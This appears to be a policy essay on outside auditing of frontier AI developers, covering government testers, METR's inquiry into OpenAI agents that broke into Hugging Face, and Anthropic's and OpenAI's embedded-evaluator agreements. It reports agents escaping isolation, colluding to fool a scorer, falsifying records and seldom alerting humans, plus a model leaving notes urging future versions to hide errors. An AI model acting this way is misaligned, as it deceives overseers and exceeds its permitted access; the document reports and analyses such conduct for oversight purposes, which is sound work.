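The British institute comes closest to the role that Stein and colleagues describe. It concentrates on dangerous abilities and safeguards, and it has built its own expertise by testing. But it lacks the guaranteed access they recommend, so a developer that disliked its findings could give it less time with the next model.

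In the United States, the June order assigns classified cyber tests to security agencies, a choice that the criterion of sensitive information supports. But the order gives no definite role to the center, which has the expertise in testing models generally. The center's latest partnership fits the paper better, because Stein and colleagues expected public and private bodies to develop audits together. Through it, the data company Scale published DualChem in October, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk from models used in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A benchmark is the sort of test that private firms can build and run.

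The EU has the legal access that the others lack. Its panel could also supply what the paper calls publicly appointed auditors, outsiders whom the government selects and the company can't dismiss. It's not yet clear whether the EU has enough people. The paper estimates, as a first approximation, that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees. A panel of 60 experts can advise and investigate particular cases, but it can't replace a permanent staff.

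### Independent of companies, dependent on politicians

The strongest argument for government testing is legal power. A private auditor has only the access that its contract or a statute provides, and even an IVO under the FRONTIER Act could only recommend changes. A public body can have the power to enter a company's premises, punish a refusal to cooperate and take a model off the market. But this argument only supports testing by agencies that have such powers, and the British and American testers don't.

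A public tester also doesn't rely on developers for business, but without a legal right of access it still needs their voluntary cooperation. OpenAI has urged the administration to give the center more resources and responsibilities. The company may value good tests, and it may also prefer a tester it has worked with since 2024 to security officials who might delay its releases.

Security clearance is a more durable advantage. To judge whether a model could help a hostile state break into a power grid, a tester may need to know which attacks that state already uses and the grid's weaknesses. Intelligence agencies can share this information with cleared officials. They could also clear some private auditors, but the government would then decide which of the auditors' employees could do the work. But secrecy can also hide poor testing, and the classified programme in the June order has no provision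 for outside checks on its quality.

Stein and colleagues count public bodies among the most independent auditors, but they consider only independence from the developer. The American experience suggests that independence from the government of the day matters too. The White House removed a director who had worked for a company it was fighting with, and stopped most of the center's public reports. Whatever the White House's reasons, developers now have grounds to wonder whether officials will treat them all alike, and the public can't check. Even a correct report might look like a reprisal if it came from such an agency and was unfavourable to Anthropic.

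Legislation could reduce this danger. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that the House science committee approved in June, would establish the center in law, so that an administration couldn't easily abolish it. A requirement to publish results, except for dangerous details, would help more, because officials would find it harder to suppress a finding if everyone expected a report. A fixed term for the director would also make dismissals like Burns's harder.

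The center's funding is a simpler problem. It received $10 million in 2026, as in each of the two previous years, and half of a two-year loan brought its total to about $15 million. The bill would provide $20 million a year. If each employee cost $200,000 in salary and overheads, 100 employees would use all of it. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He offered an amendment in committee for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center would need.

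A bigger budget wouldn't remove the limits on individual salaries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty", short periods in government between other jobs. This could bring in people who have recently built frontier models, but many would expect to return to the companies they had been testing. Critics of private auditors worry about the same conflict of interest. The administration's treatment of Burns may also discourage candidates. Most people with experience of frontier models have worked for a developer, and those from one the administration disapproves of could lose the job within days, as Burns did after four.

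## METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, the repository of AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another, but they got onto the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and copied some of Hugging Face's private data. The United States had no licensed AI auditors and no government testers with a right to enter, so an outside inquiry could happen only if OpenAI invited one.

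### The terms

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to analyse the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who joined them as METR's contractor. According to their report, they reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and expected to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

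The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI added the last question. It also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from the final week. The agreement excluded similar behaviour during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's safeguards, response and planned remedies. METR had just argued publicly for much broader investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and to judge whether the developer's remedies would work, a process that could take weeks or months.

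The investigators eventually received about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to know what to ask for. They also couldn't run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

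OpenAI let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. It cited intellectual property in limiting the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, while the investigators' private report to the company had more than 100. The investigators state on the first page that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else they considered important to the conclusions.

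OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admit in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the footnote is good evidence that an evaluator who takes no fee can still feel pressure to stay on good terms with the company.

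### Testing whether the records were complete

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts that it had selected, and then about 200 more. To check how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and at first the investigators could match only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

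The investigators had already asked for broader records on 3 August. They had offered to publish without the records if the report could describe the gap, and OpenAI had chosen that option because assembling the data would take too long. After the investigators explained in their next draft how much was missing, OpenAI assembled a set of about 1,200 transcripts with a simple keyword search. This time the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages, and the likely author of nearly all the others.

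The episode reflects well on both sides. But the investigators could not compel OpenAI to produce anything, and their only leverage was that they could publish a report listing its own gaps. If OpenAI had been content with such a report, the inquiry would have ended with less than a third of the evidence.

### Free credits and an AI reader

METR accepted no payment from OpenAI, but it used the company's models for free, a benefit it valued at about $400,000. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for the cost of an entire audit at their lowest level of assurance. OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could use the models. It raised the limit from 40 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute to 400 million at the investigators' request.

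The investigators needed the credits because the transcripts were too long and too numerous for people to read in the time available. Many ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work for all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected passages themselves.

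GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues report that one of their analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

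They didn't catch the model lying but doubted they would have noticed if it had lied. TNW reports that Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation", and that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University criticised the use of "unproven and currently flawed tools" to make up for too little human time. These criticisms apply less to a count of messages, which is easy to repeat with ordinary software, than to a judgement about an agent's motives, which depends heavily on the reader.

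### What the investigators found

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a given flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string of characters. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents soon found another way to produce the strings, but they assumed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool this scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face partly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

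| Finding | Estimate | How sure the investigators were |
|---|---|---|
| Agents using the main message board | About 1,200 | Quite sure: their records cover a bit over 90% of activity on the board, though agents sometimes communicated elsewhere |
| Agents taking part in the attack | About 700 | An AI classifier's count, which includes preparatory work such as looking for passwords |
| Agents interested in the scorer | 97 of 100 that joined at the busiest time | Had no time to inspect the classifications in detail |
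| Transcripts in which an agent had falsified part of the record | At least 96, or about 7% | Probably an undercount; all the cases found were small tests, but subtler ones could have escaped notice |
| Agents that considered alerting a human | 3 to 6, none of which did so | A scan of all the transcripts, which also produced some false alarms |

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. Some also gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. The investigators think the agents together did things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, even if it ran for a very long time. This matters for safety testing because developers usually test agents one at a time, or in small teams set up by the developers.

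### Compared with OpenAI's account

Redwood and METR published the same report. Greenblatt (2026) followed it with a short summary under the same title, which adds no separate investigation.

The outside report changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had said that all the evidence suggested the agents were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test and had broken in to get the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. An analysis agent judged that about 60% of the sampled agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, but the investigators thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still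 calls looking up solutions a primary cause, but adds that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the right answer.

OpenAI and the investigators seem to disagree about falsified records. OpenAI says in its technical report that it observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The investigators found manipulated records in the transcripts OpenAI had given them, and guessed that a scoring model would have read transcripts of the same kind. OpenAI's statement and the investigators' finding could both be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than these transcripts, or if OpenAI didn't observe every attempt. The investigators couldn't ask about the discrepancy before publication because OpenAI hadn't shown them its report.

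The investigators cited an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. It also reported that cheating had become more common during the research model's training, a finding the investigators had no opportunity to check.

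OpenAI is also the only source for the most embarrassing facts. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but were advised that they didn't need to stop the run. Agents then overloaded an internal server and caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

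OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this. But METR and Redwood could not examine the company's decisions, so their report covers the agents' conduct thoroughly but contains little about the managers' conduct. The security company CrowdStrike checked some of OpenAI's main findings, but it worked for OpenAI and assisted its lawyers.

### Was it an audit?

METR's inquiry was not an audit by the ISO/IEC definition, because the investigators had no requirements to judge OpenAI against. They answered questions of fact, but didn't say whether the company had followed its own safety framework or whether its safeguards were adequate for agents of this ability. OpenAI said it would take its own review to two internal safety bodies under that framework, so the company was left to answer the questions an auditor would have asked.

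An inquiry after an accident can be valuable without a standard, because its first purpose is to find out what happened. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the discussion forum LessWrong compared OpenAI's terms unfavourably with the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. The reader wanted a neutral investigator with similar access and full control over its report, and suggested that companies might be required by law to accept one after a serious incident. The comparison is apt because the Safety Board doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash, and the airline can't choose which week of its maintenance records the Board will study.

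### What a licensed auditor could have changed

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could have seen OpenAI's records and questioned its staff without an invitation. It could have started with the events of May, interviewed the people who let the test continue on 27 June, and compared OpenAI's account with the original logs. It would also have had to consider whether the planned remedies were good enough. It might even have obtained access to the research model if it could show a need for it.

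OpenAI could still have redacted the public version of the report, but federal officials would have had the full text before the company could influence its tone. The IVO might have worried less about being invited back, because the law would have required OpenAI to hire an IVO, though OpenAI could still have chosen a different one next time.

A licence alone would have made much less difference, because an IVO designated under California's SB 813 would still have had to agree terms with OpenAI, as METR did.

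Legal powers would not have shortened the transcripts, so a licensed auditor would also have needed AI to read them, though it could have chosen a different model from the one METR used. Hugging Face used open-source models to reconstruct the attack on its own systems, and an auditor could run such a model on OpenAI's premises without sending the records to a competitor. It could at least have given both models a sample of the transcripts to see where they disagreed. It would still have found the same gaps where agents had falsified records or system resets had erased them. It would also have had to pay for the computing, and would presumably have passed that cost on to OpenAI.

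## Anthropic's agreement with METR and the pledges behind it

METR's inquiry at OpenAI took six days and began only after the attack. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a different arrangement, under which six METR employees would work inside the company with about the same access as its own risk assessors, and Anthropic would have no veto over their findings. No law required Anthropic to agree to this. It had promised something similar in September, but Reuters reported that in early October it was still seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish.

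### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had originally called for a law. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed compulsory testing by qualified third parties. According to The Decoder, the tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could hasten the other dangers. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this system to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before airlines may fly them.

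On 12 September he published a second essay, which committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators with employee-level access, a step it would take by itself. Sam Altman promised that day that OpenAI would do the same. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors fell short of that promise.

Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Neither phrase specifies who decides what evidence can be published. When METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May, it said that the four participating companies had no editorial control, but they did approve which non-public evidence it could disclose,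 according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. On those terms, an evaluator can publish any conclusion but can still be prevented from publishing the evidence that supports it.

OpenAI's September statement had the same ambiguity. OpenAI wanted assessors to control their findings and companies to protect sensitive information, with both sides agreeing on scope and access before testing began. Evaluators published an open letter that month with their own minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

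### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems.
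2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. The company works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports of the internal teams and the outsiders.

The third commitment is weaker than it looks, because a company can choose an evaluator instead of an auditor and so may never get a verdict against an outside standard. The commitment also requires testing only whether the controls operate as the company intended. A monitor designed to check one in every thousand actions by the company's AI agents would be operating as intended if it did so, however many attacks it missed. The outsiders report to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the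 company to publish anything.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the Accord for not specifying who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Under the Accord, a firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but her reading is correct. The Accord has no conflict-of-interest rules like those in California's AB 1405. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

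Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and sets no penalties. A company could therefore break its promise to hire an outside assessor without breaking the law. If it falsely claimed to have hired one, it might be liable under consumer-protection or securities law, which gives the promise a little more weight than a private one. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify" the four steps later.

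### The dispute over publication

Two weeks after the Accord, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been asking for far more control than their September statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

The companies were afraid that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch would make leaks less likely, but also make staff less willing to talk. An employee who thinks that managers rushed a safety test is unlikely to tell METR so in front of a colleague. The bar on working at two developers would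 be a serious restriction if it applied to whole organisations, because so few are qualified. OpenAI chose METR as one of its own assessors in November, so any such rule in METR's contracts must apply to individuals.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an organisation that holds the secrets of several AI companies is an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed on 31 August two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

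Both companies disputed parts of the Reuters story. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its discussions. In current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, it had made clear that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them.

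Anthropic's answer is consistent with the story, since it concerns "current" talks and the anonymous sources agree that the company's position had changed. Anthropic also confirmed that some evaluators would need its permission to publish. Reuters had seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The contract suggests that the companies were starting from terms they already used, though it doesn't prove what they asked for in October.

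On 14 October METR published its own proposal. It asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic announced the agreement a day later, so the two had presumably settled it before the proposal came out, and METR probably meant the proposal for other developers as well.

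### What METR can see

The six METR employees have office space, Anthropic work laptops and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report.

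This should remove one of the main weaknesses of the inquiry at OpenAI, where the investigators couldn't search for records themselves. Someone who works in the building can hear about a problem and look up the records the same day. The arrangement also differs from METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which relied on material that the company chose to share. But encouraging staff to talk doesn't in itself protect those who do, and Reuters doesn't report whether the agreement guarantees the private interviews that METR had asked for.

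The team uses Anthropic's laptops, so confidential files can stay on the company's systems. But this may also let Anthropic see which files the team opens, and perhaps read its notes, unless the contract forbids it. Secure rooms have the same drawback.

Three kinds of information remain off limits, according to CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster that carried Reuters's report:

- **Customer data.** METR won't be able to read conversations between customers and Claude, which are probably the best evidence of how people misuse it. The loss is smaller for METR's usual subject, the risks of the AI agents that developers use internally.
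- **Legally privileged information**, which mainly means confidential communications with lawyers. This exclusion could matter most after an accident, when a company's lawyers often direct its internal investigation.
- **Model architecture**, the design of the network that does a model's computing. Rivals would like to know it, but it can also affect safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read its chain of thought would catch less.

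The last exclusion probably also limits white-box access, because anyone who can freely inspect a model's weights and activations can see how many layers it has and how they fit together. Anthropic could let METR run particular tests through an interface that hides these details, as Casper and colleagues proposed, but the reports don't indicate that it has. An earlier version of the Reuters story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, mentions only "certain" details of the architecture, so the exclusion may be narrower than the later wording suggests.

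### What METR can publish

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories. CNA and UA.News give customer data, privileged information and model architecture as examples, so the contract may contain others. If Anthropic removes something, METR can say publicly what kind of information it was and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information itself.

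These terms reverse the usual presumption that a company can remove non-public information. In August, OpenAI could remove almost any such information from METR's report. Suppose METR discovered that Anthropic's staff had switched off a monitor for three weeks because it slowed them down. Under OpenAI's terms, Anthropic could have removed this finding because it was not public. Under the October agreement, Anthropic could remove it only if it fell into one of the categories, and it is not customer data, legal advice or a detail of the architecture.

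The agreement will be difficult to apply when a trade secret is itself the evidence of a risk. If METR thought that a planned architecture would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, Anthropic could redact the explanation. METR could then write that it had found a serious problem with monitoring and that it considered Anthropic's redaction of technical details excessive, but readers couldn't tell who was right. No report of the agreement mentions an independent person who could see the full text and decide.

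METR's right to object should still discourage Anthropic from redacting too much, because a public complaint could embarrass the company more than the redacted text would have. But this works only if METR is willing to complain. In August the investigators admitted that worry about deterring companies had influenced their report, and METR has more to lose from a dispute now that it has six people inside Anthropic. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

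### Anthropic's three tiers

METR's terms are the best that Anthropic offers. The company is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, which CNA describes as follows.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Its findings, without approval, subject to redactions it can challenge publicly | Nobody named |
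| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish once the new review is finished.

In September Anthropic named Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before the two had worked out what Faculty would see or how it would report. Faculty's planned work includes attacking models and testing whether they behave as intended. By mid-October Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also in talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack.

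Anthropic justifies the first tier by saying that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a working relationship. These evaluators may well make mistakes, and a review of biological risks may contain dangerous details, but Anthropic doesn't need the power to block a whole report to address either problem. It could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, and remove dangerous details with the same limited redactions it can require of METR.

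That power makes first-tier reports less informative even if Anthropic never uses it, because a reader who sees a favourable review can't know whether an unfavourable one would have appeared. The evaluator also hopes for promotion to a higher tier, and Anthropic decides who gets it. Reviews in this tier don't meet the standard Amodei set in September, which was publication without editorial control, and biological weapons are one of the gravest risks that anyone reviews for the company.

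### Are the six like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is partly sound. Resident examiners see ordinary working days, not just what the bank has prepared for an annual visit, and they learn whom to ask. They can notice that a committee has stopped meeting or that a warning has gone unanswered for a month. METR's team could do this too if it stays long enough.

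US bank examiners have legal backing that METR lacks. Federal law entitles them to see a bank's records, and the agencies that employ them can fine the bank, order it to change its practices and remove its managers. The bank can't turn examiners away because it dislikes their reports. METR's access depends on its agreement with Anthropic, which Anthropic could presumably end or decline to renew. METR can't compel anyone to answer a question, fix a problem or delay a release.

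An American bank can show its regulator privileged documents without losing the right to withhold them from other people. Anthropic has no such protection if it shows its lawyers' advice to METR, so a court might order it to give the same advice to someone suing it. A contract can't provide this protection, which makes the exclusion of privileged information easier to defend.

METR has more freedom to publish its findings than an American bank examiner. Examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential, and the regulator deals with most problems privately. This confidentiality is tolerable because the regulator can force a bank to act. METR can only tell people what it found, so its influence depends on its right to publish.

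Anthropic can't give METR a regulator's powers, and Amodei asked in June for a law that would have given some of those powers to a government agency. The comparison therefore describes the method fairly, but it would mislead readers about how much control anyone outside Anthropic now has over the company.

### Can six people cover a frontier developer?

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison with banks "works against" Anthropic. In comments collected by Global Security Mag, he points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, who rotate, and decades of established procedure. He expects six people who also have to design their own tests to spend most of their time keeping up with the material that employee-level access gives them, including risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results. Auditors in that position, he says, find real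 problems in the areas they reach, and readers then assume the rest is fine. He would treat the findings as those of a pilot and watch whether Anthropic expands the team as its models become more capable.

He is right if the claim is that METR audits Anthropic as a whole, which is what Brundage and colleagues want an auditor to do. Six people might reach the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance on selected questions, but not for every model and team at once.

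METR's task is narrower, however. It assesses risks, incidents and safety practices, and has mostly examined particular arguments in Anthropic's risk reports, while SecureBio handles biology. The effort is also much larger than the last one, in which three investigators spent at most 18 working days between them at OpenAI's offices in August. A full-time team of six does as much work in three days. Employees who know where the problems are can save the team a lot of searching.

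The team will still need AI to read the records of Anthropic's internal agents. If it uses Claude for this, it will depend on the developer's own model, as the investigators at OpenAI did. A bigger team could check more of the AI's work by hand.

Money should be less of an obstacle than finding specialists and getting Anthropic to let more of them in. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, although that has to pay for all its research. John Strand, who owns another security company, told Global Security Mag that the agreement was "the best news I've seen all week" and hoped it would become standard. If it did, every developer would compete for evaluators from the same few organisations.

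### What METR has published since

On 20 October, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, and on 5 November it published a review of the section on automated research and development. With SecureBio's review of the third section, outsiders will have examined all three main threats that the report discusses.

METR doesn't say in its list of publications whether either review used the new access. The first appeared only five days after the announcement, so much of the work probably came earlier, though the team may have started working under the agreement before Anthropic announced it. METR had also reviewed three of the company's earlier risk reports without employee-level access. After its critical review in May, METR issued an updated version that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. It promised another update if the revised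 report differed from what it expected in a way that affected its opinion. So outside criticism could lead Anthropic to revise a risk report even before the agreement.

A better test of the agreement would be a report on something Anthropic had not already written about, such as an incident that METR learned of from staff. As of 5 November, METR's list included no such report. METR has said that its report on the embedded work will describe the scope, access and other limitations. That should let readers judge whether the six people with laptops and desks at Anthropic learned anything the company would not have told a visitor.

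## OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, a month after Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, OpenAI named four organisations that would examine its models from inside the company. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that studies the computations inside AI models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them embedded assessors. Each has its own agreement and subject, but all four deal with alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

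The assessments focus on models that OpenAI is still training or using internally. Outside groups had tested early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But, as TecnoAndroid notes in *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, AI companies usually called in outsiders only when a model was almost ready for launch. That was too late to catch misbehaviour as it developed in training.

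### Transluce, METR and Goodfire

Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. Its staff will review how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. If a test often misses such behaviour, a good result is little evidence that the model is free of it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' complete chains of thought. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused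 and how this affected its conclusions. It hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Transluce controls the text of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because the most worrying model may be one the public has never seen. Under these terms, METR and Redwood could have published almost nothing about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because nearly all of them ran on an unreleased model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings.

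METR's main task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards it for success. METR can question checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and read transcripts and monitoring records from the run. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by thezvi, METR decides what to look for within those limits. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitors, similar to one METR carried out recently.

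OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones reports that METR had wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying the same questions. METR can use checkpoints and transcripts to show that a model misbehaved, but it might need the training code to find out why, because testing whether a particular reward caused the misbehaviour could require changing the reward and repeating part of the training.

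Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour by using Goodfire's software to analyse what happens inside models. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and that seems right. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a company improve its product is different from checking the product for the public. The arrangement also means that the assessor whose work centres on the models' internals reports mainly to the developer.

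### Apollo's four claims

Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will assess whether OpenAI's models subvert their developers' intentions, for example by secretly weakening the controls on themselves or on later models, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI and Apollo have divided the question into four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
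3. The models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

The claims depend on one another. A model might pass every test because it recognises tests, and earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can behave differently when they detect one. Records of internal use help because they show what models do in ordinary work. But a clean record is reassuring only if OpenAI's monitors could have caught a model that was hiding its intentions.

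The claim about training is the hardest to check from outside. OpenAI has reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Suppose a model left such notes in 200 of 10,000 attempts, and those attempts scored 0.8 on average, against 0.6 for the rest. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, so this training might have encouraged the notes. But the model might also have left more notes on easy tasks, so Apollo would have to compare attempts at the same task. That comparison requires the scores and transcripts, which OpenAI has agreed to provide where they are relevant.

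Apollo will work in two stages and publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. The first stage presumably covers the claim about training. For that stage, OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, records of how it intervened in training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. Apollo will also get computing power for its own tests.

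OpenAI can withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, that would create a security risk or that it needs to protect as intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others.

This arrangement is closer to an audit than METR's inquiry in August was, because the claims are written down in advance and there is evidence to test them against. But all four claims are about the models. Apollo could find that OpenAI's monitors reliably detect subversion and never check whether staff act on the alarms, which they failed to do before the attack on Hugging Face.

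### From a conversation to a published finding

Two terms could determine how much the public learns. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.

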